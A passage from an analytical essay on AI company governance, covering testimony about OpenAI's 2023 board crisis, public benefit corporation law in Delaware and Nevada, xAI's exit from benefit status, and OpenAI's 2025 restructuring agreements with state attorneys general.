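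Toner gave a fuller account that May. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said two executives had described psychological abuse and supplied documents to support their complaints.

The directors' case against Altman drew on a 52-page memo that Sutskever, according to his deposition, wrote at the request of the outside directors. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email and withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He admitted that he had not spoken to several of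 the people whose experiences he described. He said that it had not occurred to him to do so and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

Some of that knowledge came out in court in May 2026. In recorded testimony, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she also testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. This kind of allegation was second-hand in Sutskever's memo, but Murati was testifying under oath about what Altman had said to her directly.

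McCauley described similar problems in a deposition that The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered. She had joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic that its structure could resist pressure from investors. But directors could use that structure only if management kept them informed, and by 2023 they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". OpenAI's board could not count on learning what it needed to know in time, because much of its information came from the CEO, whom it most needed to judge.

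Altman denied that the board had dismissed him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. The court never decided who was right, because Musk's case failed on other grounds. The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, because he kept a stake in it worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Four former insiders gave broadly similar accounts under oath, so it now seems likely that the directors had serious grounds for distrust, even though they investigated those grounds poorly.

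### Why a valid decision did not hold

The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a charity's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. In a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, Altman also said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. The directors could appoint a new chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person, and a company like OpenAI is worth little without its researchers and the computers they use.

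An employee who resigns alone in protest usually gives up a good job without changing anything, but if nearly everyone resigns, the company can't operate and the employees can keep working together elsewhere. The letter showed OpenAI's staff how many others were willing to leave, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving. The signatories did not commit themselves, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Nobody knows how many would have left, and the directors could find out only by risking the whole company.

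By November 18, the day after the dismissal, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a Microsoft subsidiary to house OpenAI's staff, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its existing technology. In an interview at the time, Nadella said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". He testified that he had meant technology, not control. Even so, few other employers could have taken in the whole staff and let them continue the same work on the same machines.

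Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he wanted to stop the staff from scattering to rivals or a new start-up, and he had no need to make a demand. Toner testified that the offer made the employees' threats much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission.

Sutskever described a meeting in which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer follows from OpenAI's founding documents, under which the charity existed to make AGI benefit humanity and the business was only a means to that end. It still sounds reckless, and Sutskever disagreed with it in those circumstances. A board willing to lose the company would have been hard to threaten, but Microsoft's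 offer made that position much harder to hold, because the staff would probably have rebuilt the laboratory inside a conventional company with no charity above it. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have lost control of the work without slowing it down.

That weekend the directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the management of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have been somewhat like the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, although no one had announced that Anthropic was. OpenAI's employees probably would not have accepted a merger.

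The directors consulted almost nobody before dismissing Altman. If they had consulted staff or Microsoft, he might have found out in time to stop them, but their secrecy left them with no senior manager ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He told the court that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan. McCauley testified that directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

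It is still unclear why the directors explained so little after the dismissal became public. They may have wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. Most of their written evidence came from Murati, who was by then running the company and negotiating for Altman's return. Publishing the memo would have exposed her and shown how little of it anyone had checked. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and three part-time directors who would not say what he had done.

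The board formally kept its authority to the end, and Altman confirmed in court that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their successors. But they were choosing from candidates that other people found acceptable. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman testified he was willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and a new one would work with him. He and his colleagues also asked Nadella about candidates. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

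Nadella said in his defence, GeekWire reports, that OpenAI could have ignored his suggestions. It could have, but it had good reason not to antagonise its main supplier of money and computing power at that moment. Nadella also said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

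### What each side stood to lose

When the board removed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their holdings to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Nobody could expect Thrive to pay that much if the staff walked out. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

No public record shows how much equity each employee owned, but Microsoft's plans give a rough idea. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on Altman and his team at nearly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Either figure is around a third of OpenAI's valuation. Split evenly among 770 people, the money would come to between $32 million and $38 million each, though senior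 staff would surely have received much more than junior staff. Presumably most of it would have replaced the equity that employees left behind at OpenAI.

Microsoft stood to lose the $13 billion it had committed and the far larger return it hoped for. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency" by outsourcing much of the core development work to OpenAI. Microsoft had also diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. Its shares fell nearly 3% after the news. Some of OpenAI's other investors considered marking their stakes down to zero. The charity also stood to lose its claim on all profit above the investors' caps.

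Altman had told the Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, although he had an indirect interest through another company. He mainly stood to lose his position. Sutskever had far more money at stake. In 2026, his $7 billion stake was about 0.8% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. If he owned the same fraction in 2023, his holding was worth roughly $700 million at the price Thrive was offering. He said he had not been worried about it.

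The outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they were more financially independent than most boards. Critics have questioned their independence on other grounds. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold its own chatbot service. OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with family ties to Anthropic's founders. Neither connection shows that anyone voted for private advantage, but Toner's support for a merger with Anthropic makes the question fair. The directors' lack of a stake also weakened them in the negotiations. Microsoft could offer the staff billions of dollars, and the directors had nothing comparable to offer.

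### The structure, the directors or the staff

If Altman's description of a governance failure is right, the structure was at fault. The charity controlled OpenAI only as long as the people who supplied labour and computers accepted its control, so any board that dismissed a popular chief executive would have met the same resistance. Microsoft's conduct supports this view, since Nadella began preparing an alternative within a day, before anyone had explained the decision to him. Murati's conduct also supports it, since she knew the evidence against Altman better than almost anyone and still worked for his return. This suggests that a fuller explanation might not have won over the rest of the staff.

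Nadella blamed the directors, whose handling of the affair he called "amateur city". Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A more careful board could have hired a law firm to investigate before the dismissal instead of leaving that to its successors. It could have interviewed the people named in the memo and found a new chief executive who knew the evidence and supported the decision. It could also have given employees two or three concrete examples of what Altman had done. OpenAI's structure gave the board the power to do all of this, and Shear's demand for evidence suggests that it might have made a difference.

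But delay was also risky, because each extra witness might tell Altman and the directors could easily lose their majority. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever found it close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, the directors would have lost their four-vote majority. They may have hurried partly because they had little time to act.

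The employees' motives are harder to judge. Protecting the share sale does not explain all of their behavior, because some of them acted against their financial interest. The three researchers who resigned on Friday, and the dozens who announced their departure on Sunday, did so before Microsoft had publicly promised anyone a job. They could probably have found well-paid work anywhere, but they were risking valuable equity. Murati and others wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which sounds more like loyalty to colleagues than concern for a share price.

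Loyalty to the mission is a less convincing explanation. The signatories accused the directors of lacking care for it, but they were themselves threatening to move to a company with no cap on profits and no charity in control. They may have believed that the mission depended on the team and would survive a change of owner. Fear may also have played a part, since Toner said that many employees expected retaliation if they did not support Altman. Niebuhr thought that sincere devotion to a group could make the group harder to restrain. Even employees who cared nothing for money could therefore have defeated the board, the one body with the authority to put the mission ahead of the company.

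The total of 747 signatures is not enough to determine whether employees signed mainly for money, because almost everyone signed. The order in which they signed would help. If recent hires with little equity signed as early and as readily as veterans with a great deal, money was probably not the main reason. Private messages from that weekend, and the reasons of the 23 people who did not sign, would also help.

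Separating the structure's faults from the directors' would require knowing what the directors told Murati, Shear and Nadella, and how each responded. WilmerHale's interview notes may contain some of this, but OpenAI has not published them. If people who saw the full evidence still insisted on Altman's return, the decision would probably have been reversed even if the directors had prepared better. Murati's behaviour suggests this, but she is only one person, and she was trying to hold together a company whose staff were already leaving.

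## What public benefit corporation law requires, and how xAI left it

The directors of OpenAI's charity owed investors nothing, but their dismissal of Altman still did not last. Most founders who want a company to serve the public start instead with an ordinary company, whose directors do owe duties to stockholders. These founders need legal permission to put anything else ahead of profit, and the public benefit corporation provides it. Anthropic and OpenAI now use this form, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used Nevada's version for just over a year.

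### The duty to stockholders

The best-known statement of the duty comes from the Dodge brothers' suit against Henry Ford. *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Ostrander, 1919), the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion, put the company's surplus at almost $112 million and its cash and municipal bonds at nearly $54 million. The company could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Ford planned to cut the price of each car by $80, which meant giving up $40 million on 500,000 cars unless the lower price brought in more buyers.

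The court accepted that directors normally decide on dividends and that judges should intervene only for fraud, bad faith or an abuse of discretion. The company had so much cash that the court could probably have ordered a payment on that ground alone. But it added the remark about stockholders' profit that made the case famous and that Rhee (2023) considers gratuitous. Ford had invited the remark by presenting his plan as a way to spread the benefits of industry. If he had argued only that cheaper cars would make the company richer in the long run, the judges would have found it harder to object.

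Delaware's courts have also protected stockholders when directors openly put other aims first. In *Revlon* (1986), the state's Supreme Court held that directors who have decided to sell a company for cash must seek the best price for its stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling stockholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, wanted to keep it a community service and had adopted a defence against eBay, which owned over a quarter of the stock. A Delaware judge struck the defence down, writing that directors of a for-profit corporation could not adopt a policy that openly aimed not to maximise its economic value for stockholders.

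### Delaware's statute

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) three years later. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. A benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on some group or interest other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples range from artistic to technological effects, so nearly any lawful business could find one that fits. The company must also identify itself as a PBC in its charter, on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting.

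Section 365 requires directors to balance this benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of those affected, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A board might therefore comply whether it nearly always favoured profit or often gave it up. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts observed that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

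Under the same section, directors who strike the balance badly still satisfy their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict over the balance, although a director with a large holding gains when the board favors profit.

Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty, provided the director had no conflict of interest and the charter does not set a stricter rule. A successful plaintiff might therefore win a court order but no money from the directors.

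Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses its own success. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless its charter or bylaws require it to, and they can also require more frequent reports. Two years is a long time in AI, so a stockholder could learn of a decision long after anyone could reverse it.

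### Who may sue, and how much stock they need

Under Section 365, directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on any harm the company does them. Only stockholders can demand that the board balance these people's interests properly. People the company harms may still sue under other laws, such as those on pollution or defective products.

Section 367 narrows the group further by requiring the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. According to H2O, a collection of free legal casebooks, ordinary corporations have no minimum shareholding for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

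The minimum is far higher in a large private company. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in 2026, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion, which only a few investors could hold. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, the $2 million minimum is about 24,100 shares, so 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue together. They would also have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, including having owned stock when the board made the decision.

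Going public therefore gave many more investors the power to enforce Anthropic's promise. A pension fund could meet the minimum, as could a campaign group with $2 million to invest, which it could recover by selling the shares later. But most investors have little reason to bring such a case. They would be paying lawyers to make the company give up profit, and if they won, their own shares might fall. Directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could instead sue them for doing too much for the public. Investors seem more likely to bring that kind of case.

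If Ford's company had been a PBC, it could have named cheap transport and employment as its public benefits, and a court would have had much less reason to order the dividend. The Dodges, who owned a tenth of the stock, could still have sued, but the workers whose lost wages Niebuhr tried to add up could not have unless they had bought 2% of the company.

State attorneys general do not fill this gap, because their authority over OpenAI came from its charity, and a PBC is not a charity. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), a survey from New York University's law school, describes them as the referees of OpenAI's move to the PBC form. The Center expects them to take a growing interest in companies such as Anthropic, but notes that smaller companies are unlikely to attract the same attention.

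### An easier way in and out

When Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its stock to become one. Stockholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. In 2015 Delaware lowered the approval requirement to two-thirds, the same as the requirement for giving up the status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still listed section 363 under the heading of votes and appraisal rights.

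The 2020 amendments removed those special rules, so a company now becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by an ordinary charter amendment. Section 363 now only bars a nonprofit corporation without stock, such as OpenAI's charity, from merging with a PBC. The amendments also added the protections for directors who own stock in the company, or who fail to balance the required interests but have no conflict of interest.

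Easier exit probably made the form more attractive, because investors could adopt it without fearing that a minority would block them from leaving. It also weakened the public's protection. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, a founder who controls the board and 51% of the votes can usually remove the benefit purpose, and members of the public who relied on it have no vote.

### How xAI left

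Musk's xAI registered in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes the company's purpose, which is to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording closely follows the general purpose that Nevada gives every benefit corporation.

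On paper, Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in several ways. The table compares the Delaware statute with the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | General benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific benefit |
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider seven factors, including workers, communities and the environment |
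| Report | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to stockholders and on any company website |
| Standard | The board's own | One from an independent body |
| Who may sue | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company if less | The company, a director, holders of 2% of a class, holders of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorise |
| Leaving | Normally a majority of voting shares | Two-thirds of every class, even those without votes |

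The most important difference may be that Nevada lets a founder authorise other plaintiffs, such as a charity or a workers' group, to enforce the company's purpose. Delaware's minimum shareholding seems to rule this out. But Nevada doesn't require founders to authorise anyone. It also bars money damages against the company for failing to create a public benefit, and directors there owe no more duty to the public than Delaware's do.

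For the annual report, the company can assess its own compliance using an independent body's standard, and nobody has to audit the assessment. The Decoder reported incorrectly that an outsider must assess compliance each year.

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its charitable purpose. The company made no announcement. A year later Fortune (2025) still described it as a public benefit corporation, and so did Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff. The change became widely known only when CNBC found it in Nevada's public records later in 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises CNBC's findings, adds that xAI had never delivered an annual benefit report. No public explanation from the company has turned up.

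The missing report may be a smaller lapse than it seems. Nevada law gives a company 120 days after the end of its financial year to deliver one. If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first report was due on April 29, 2024, so it missed at most one deadline before giving up its public benefit status. Still, it gave up that status without giving the public the account of its conduct that the law required.

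Nevada's two-thirds vote requirement did not keep xAI a public benefit corporation. How each class of shareholders voted is not public, but xAI was still a young company under Musk's control. A supermajority requirement protects a company's purpose only if shareholders who want to keep that purpose hold enough votes. When one founder dominates the company, the requirement mainly stops other shareholders from removing the purpose without the founder's support.

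A month after giving up public benefit status, xAI began using dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. MediaPost reports that the company and its supplier had not delivered the pollution controls they promised, and that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI under the Clean Air Act. The timing does not show that xAI gave up the status in order to run the turbines. The benefit statute would have required its director to consider the local environment, but the director could have done so and still run them. Memphis residents could not have enforced that duty, whereas the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters without owning their stock.

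xAI later combined with X, Musk's social media company, and then with SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) shows that the parent company, X.AI Holdings, had a single director, who judged the deal fair and recommended it to the stockholders. Musk signed for xAI as its president. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion. When the deal closed in February, X.AI Holdings became a limited liability company with SpaceX as its only owner. By June, according to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), SpaceX was preparing to sell more than 555 million shares to the public.

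If X.AI Holdings had been a Nevada benefit corporation, a merger that ended this status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of its stock. Investors could perhaps have used that vote to bargain, though probably for a better price rather than to keep the benefit status. Nevada's general company law gave them little other leverage. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) explains that directors in Nevada are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law, and that a controlling stockholder's duties are narrow. In Delaware, by contrast, a court often examines both the price and the process when a controlling stockholder is on both sides of a deal.

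### Whether the form changes conduct

Several PBCs have traded on stock exchanges for years. The insurer Lemonade listed in 2020 and gives some unclaimed premiums to charities that its customers choose. Warby Parker listed in 2021 and donates glasses when customers buy a pair. In February 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Veeva's stated public benefits include making the industries it serves more productive.

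Public investors have accepted the form at these companies, but that is little evidence of whether it restrains anyone. Warby Parker began donating glasses in 2010, before Delaware had public benefit corporations. Veeva's purpose is mostly to do good work for its customers, and its stockholders may have approved the change so readily because they expected it to cost them nothing. A large and lasting conflict between profit and the stated benefit would be a better test, and none of the three is known for facing one.

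Broader evidence is also limited. The Grunin Center could verify close to 7,000 benefit corporations, in 13 jurisdictions. Of these, 3,057 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing. Delaware, probably one of the main centres, publishes no complete list, which makes it hard for researchers to compare benefit corporations with similar ordinary companies. Researchers also have to separate the effect of the legal form from the effect of the founders' character, since a generous founder might have behaved the same way in an ordinary company. No court decision overruling a PBC's directors for neglecting the public has turned up. Boards may have behaved well, but the restrictions on suing are a more likely explanation.

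The Grunin Center compares how Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, responded in early 2026 when the Pentagon wanted broad discretion over how it used AI models. Anthropic refused terms that it thought left too little protection against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract after adding a restriction of its own, and maintained that this contract had stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. Both companies could defend their choice as a benefit to the public. The Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form "did not function as a governance constraint". This is only one comparison, and the two contracts were not identical, but the result is consistent with a statute that lets directors decide how to balance competing interests.

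### What permission is worth

Defenders of the form can accept most of this and still defend it on the grounds that its purpose is to let willing directors turn down a profitable deal, and that forcing unwilling directors to do so was never realistic. Anthropic's directors could defend refusing a government contract as part of their legal duty, even if the refusal brought no commercial benefit. An ordinary board would have needed a commercial reason. It might have found one, since Anthropic's app rose to first in the download charts while many people deleted ChatGPT, but it could not have counted on that in advance.

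The permission matters most when someone offers to buy the company. One expert told the Associated Press that Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter was an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. The directors of Twitter, an ordinary Delaware corporation, accepted $54.20 a share and sued to make Musk pay when he tried to withdraw. An ordinary board may refuse to sell if it believes the company is worth more in the long run, but once it decides to sell for cash, it has to pursue the best price. A PBC's board could accept a lower price from a buyer it trusted more with the company's purpose.

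The form also lets directors state their real reasons. Niebuhr complained that groups present self-interest as morality, but company law has sometimes encouraged directors to present moral reasons as self-interest. When a board can record its real reason, its successors and employees can hold it to that reason, even if they cannot enforce it in court.

This makes the form valuable to directors who already want to use it, but stockholders ordinarily elect those directors, and the Delaware statute doesn't stop them from electing replacements who would sign the deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to address this by giving the power to choose directors to someone other than ordinary investors. OpenAI gave it to a charity, and Anthropic gave it to a trust.

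## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general

OpenAI's charity kept the power to choose directors after the crisis of November 2023, but on December 27, 2024, its board proposed to give that power up. Under the plan, OpenAI's capped-profit business would become a Delaware PBC that would issue ordinary shares and run its own affairs. The charity would receive some of the shares and become a grant-maker. OpenAI said the charity would pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter, doubted that a charity with this focus would still have the same mission.

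Ten months later OpenAI restructured on different terms that left the charity in control. Much of the credit belongs to Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, elected officials who held no OpenAI shares or board seats.

### Why investors wanted the cap gone

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, from investors who could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 a group led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on returns by the end of the year.

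These investors were paying far more than the first ones had. Someone who bought in at a $300 billion valuation, with returns capped at six times the investment, would stop gaining once the company was worth about $1.8 trillion, or somewhat more after dilution. People who invest at such a price often hope for more. The separately negotiated caps also made a stock market listing difficult, because shares on an exchange have to be interchangeable.

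In May 2025 Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were several strong competitors. If competition makes enormous profits unlikely, however, a cap costs investors little, and they have little reason to insist on removing it. SoftBank's group made $20 billion in funding conditional on the cap's removal, which suggests that the group thought such profits quite possible.

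### Objections from outside the boardroom

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI had recruited people partly by pointing to the charity's control and that ending that control would violate the mission. Later that month the Not for Private Gain letter asked the two attorneys general to step in. Its signatories cared more about the charity keeping control than about the price it would get for giving it up. They did not think that grants for health or education could replace a say in how OpenAI built AGI.

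Musk asked a federal judge to block the restructuring while his case went ahead. She refused in March 2025 but offered him an early trial. In February, he and a group of investors had offered the charity $97.4 billion for its assets, including its control of the business. The bid was equal to 62% of OpenAI's most recent valuation at the time, and the directors rejected it. Musk had an obvious commercial motive because he owned xAI, a competitor. But the bid still mattered, because a charity's directors may not hand over its assets for less than they are worth, and anyone reviewing the restructuring could now compare its terms with a cash offer.

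### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also attributes the change to Jennings's review, which began before OpenAI published its plan.

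Jennings supervises nonprofits incorporated in Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state statute that makes Bonta primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets in California, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring. They did not need to be sure of winning, because a lawsuit could easily have lasted past SoftBank's deadline.

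The attorneys general were in a much stronger position than the directors who dismissed Altman. OpenAI's staff could not escape the attorneys general by moving to Microsoft, and each month of delay put more pressure on OpenAI than on them.

OpenAI did not admit wrongdoing. In a letter to Bonta ten days after the reversal, OpenAI (2025) said that it was and would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would fail once people understood the facts. Despite the reversal, investors still got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, and the rest of the negotiation was largely about what the charity would receive in exchange and how secure its control would be.

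The attorneys general also used their leverage on matters outside corporate structure. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson et al., 2025) describes a letter the attorneys general sent to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and news reports linking similar conversations to suicides. In it, they reminded the board that OpenAI's restructuring was "subject to review".

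### The terms of October 2025

Bonta signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that she had hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. She had focused on keeping the safety mission ahead of profit, keeping the charity in control, and securing fair treatment for the charity, including access to OpenAI's technology.

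The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), this stake was worth $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft got 27%, worth $135 billion, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

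The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock, not through its 26% stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole", so other stockholders may also be able to remove them. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

The charity lost its sole power to decide when a system counted as AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any such decision, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI is verified. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also kept its rights to confidential research methods until AGI is verified or 2030, whichever comes first. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud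 supplier, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The Foundation influences safety most directly through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, Altman was one of its four leading members and it could only make recommendations to the board. That September, more than a year before the deal with the attorneys general, the board reorganised the committee without him, made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair, and gave it the power to delay releases. But a board can normally take back a power it has given a committee. Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, holds its approval right by contract, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

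### The undertakings one by one

The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the memorandum. Delaware's conditions address nearly the same subjects but don't include the promise to stay in California.

| Undertaking | How someone can enforce it |
|---|---|
| 1. Both headquarters stay in California | California can sue, but the promise yields to the mission and the directors' legal duties |
| 2. The Foundation appoints PBC directors and can remove them | The Foundation uses its Class N stock, which it may also choose to give up |
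| 3. The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | The Foundation can refuse any change to the PBC's charter on this point |
| 4. The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | Anyone can check, and California can sue |
| 5 and 6. The Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public | Either attorney general can sue under charity law |
| 7. The PBC needs written approval for six kinds of change, including a sale of the company | The Foundation can refuse, and sue if the PBC goes ahead |
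| 8. PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the PBC's charter, so the Foundation can probably sue as a stockholder; California can also sue |
| 9. The safety committee has a right of approval over the PBC's safety actions | The Foundation can enforce its contract with the PBC, and California gets a copy |
| 10. The committee's chair stays off the PBC's board but attends its meetings | The chair can report missing information to the Foundation or the states |
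| 11. The committee can halt a release | The committee gives the order; California gets notice before its authority changes |
| 12. OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | California can sue, but the text sets no standard |
| 13. The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what it reasonably needs |
| 14. A second director serves only the Foundation within a year | California can sue once the deadline passes |
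| 15 and 16. Most PBC directors are independent, and they alone fill three key committees | California can sue, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| 17. The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | California can sue over a missing report more easily than over a weak one |
| 18. Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and PBC managers do so quarterly | The office can insist on the meetings |
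| 19. The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, mission, Class N rights or headquarters | California can use the time to ask a court for an order |
| 20. The Foundation pays for experts who help the state review such changes | The state sends the bill |
| 21. Directors on both boards train in their duties every year | California can sue, but the training may change little |

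California takes disputes over its memorandum with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Jennings issued a statement instead of signing a contract, so she would presumably rely on her general authority over Delaware charities. Employees, critics and the public are not parties to either document and would have to persuade one of the attorneys general to act.

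The eighth undertaking is much stricter than the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may not consider investors' financial interests at all, and an investor who loses money because of a safety delay would have a very weak case against them. But the undertaking's effect depends heavily on what counts as a safety decision. According to Not For Private Gain, the definition includes everything the safety committee decides. A question that executives treat as purely commercial, such as how soon to launch a product, might never reach the committee.

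California can only object to a change of control during the 21-day notice period. It has no veto and would have to convince a judge. The Foundation's board can surrender its Class N stock, much as OpenAI's board proposed to do in 2024.

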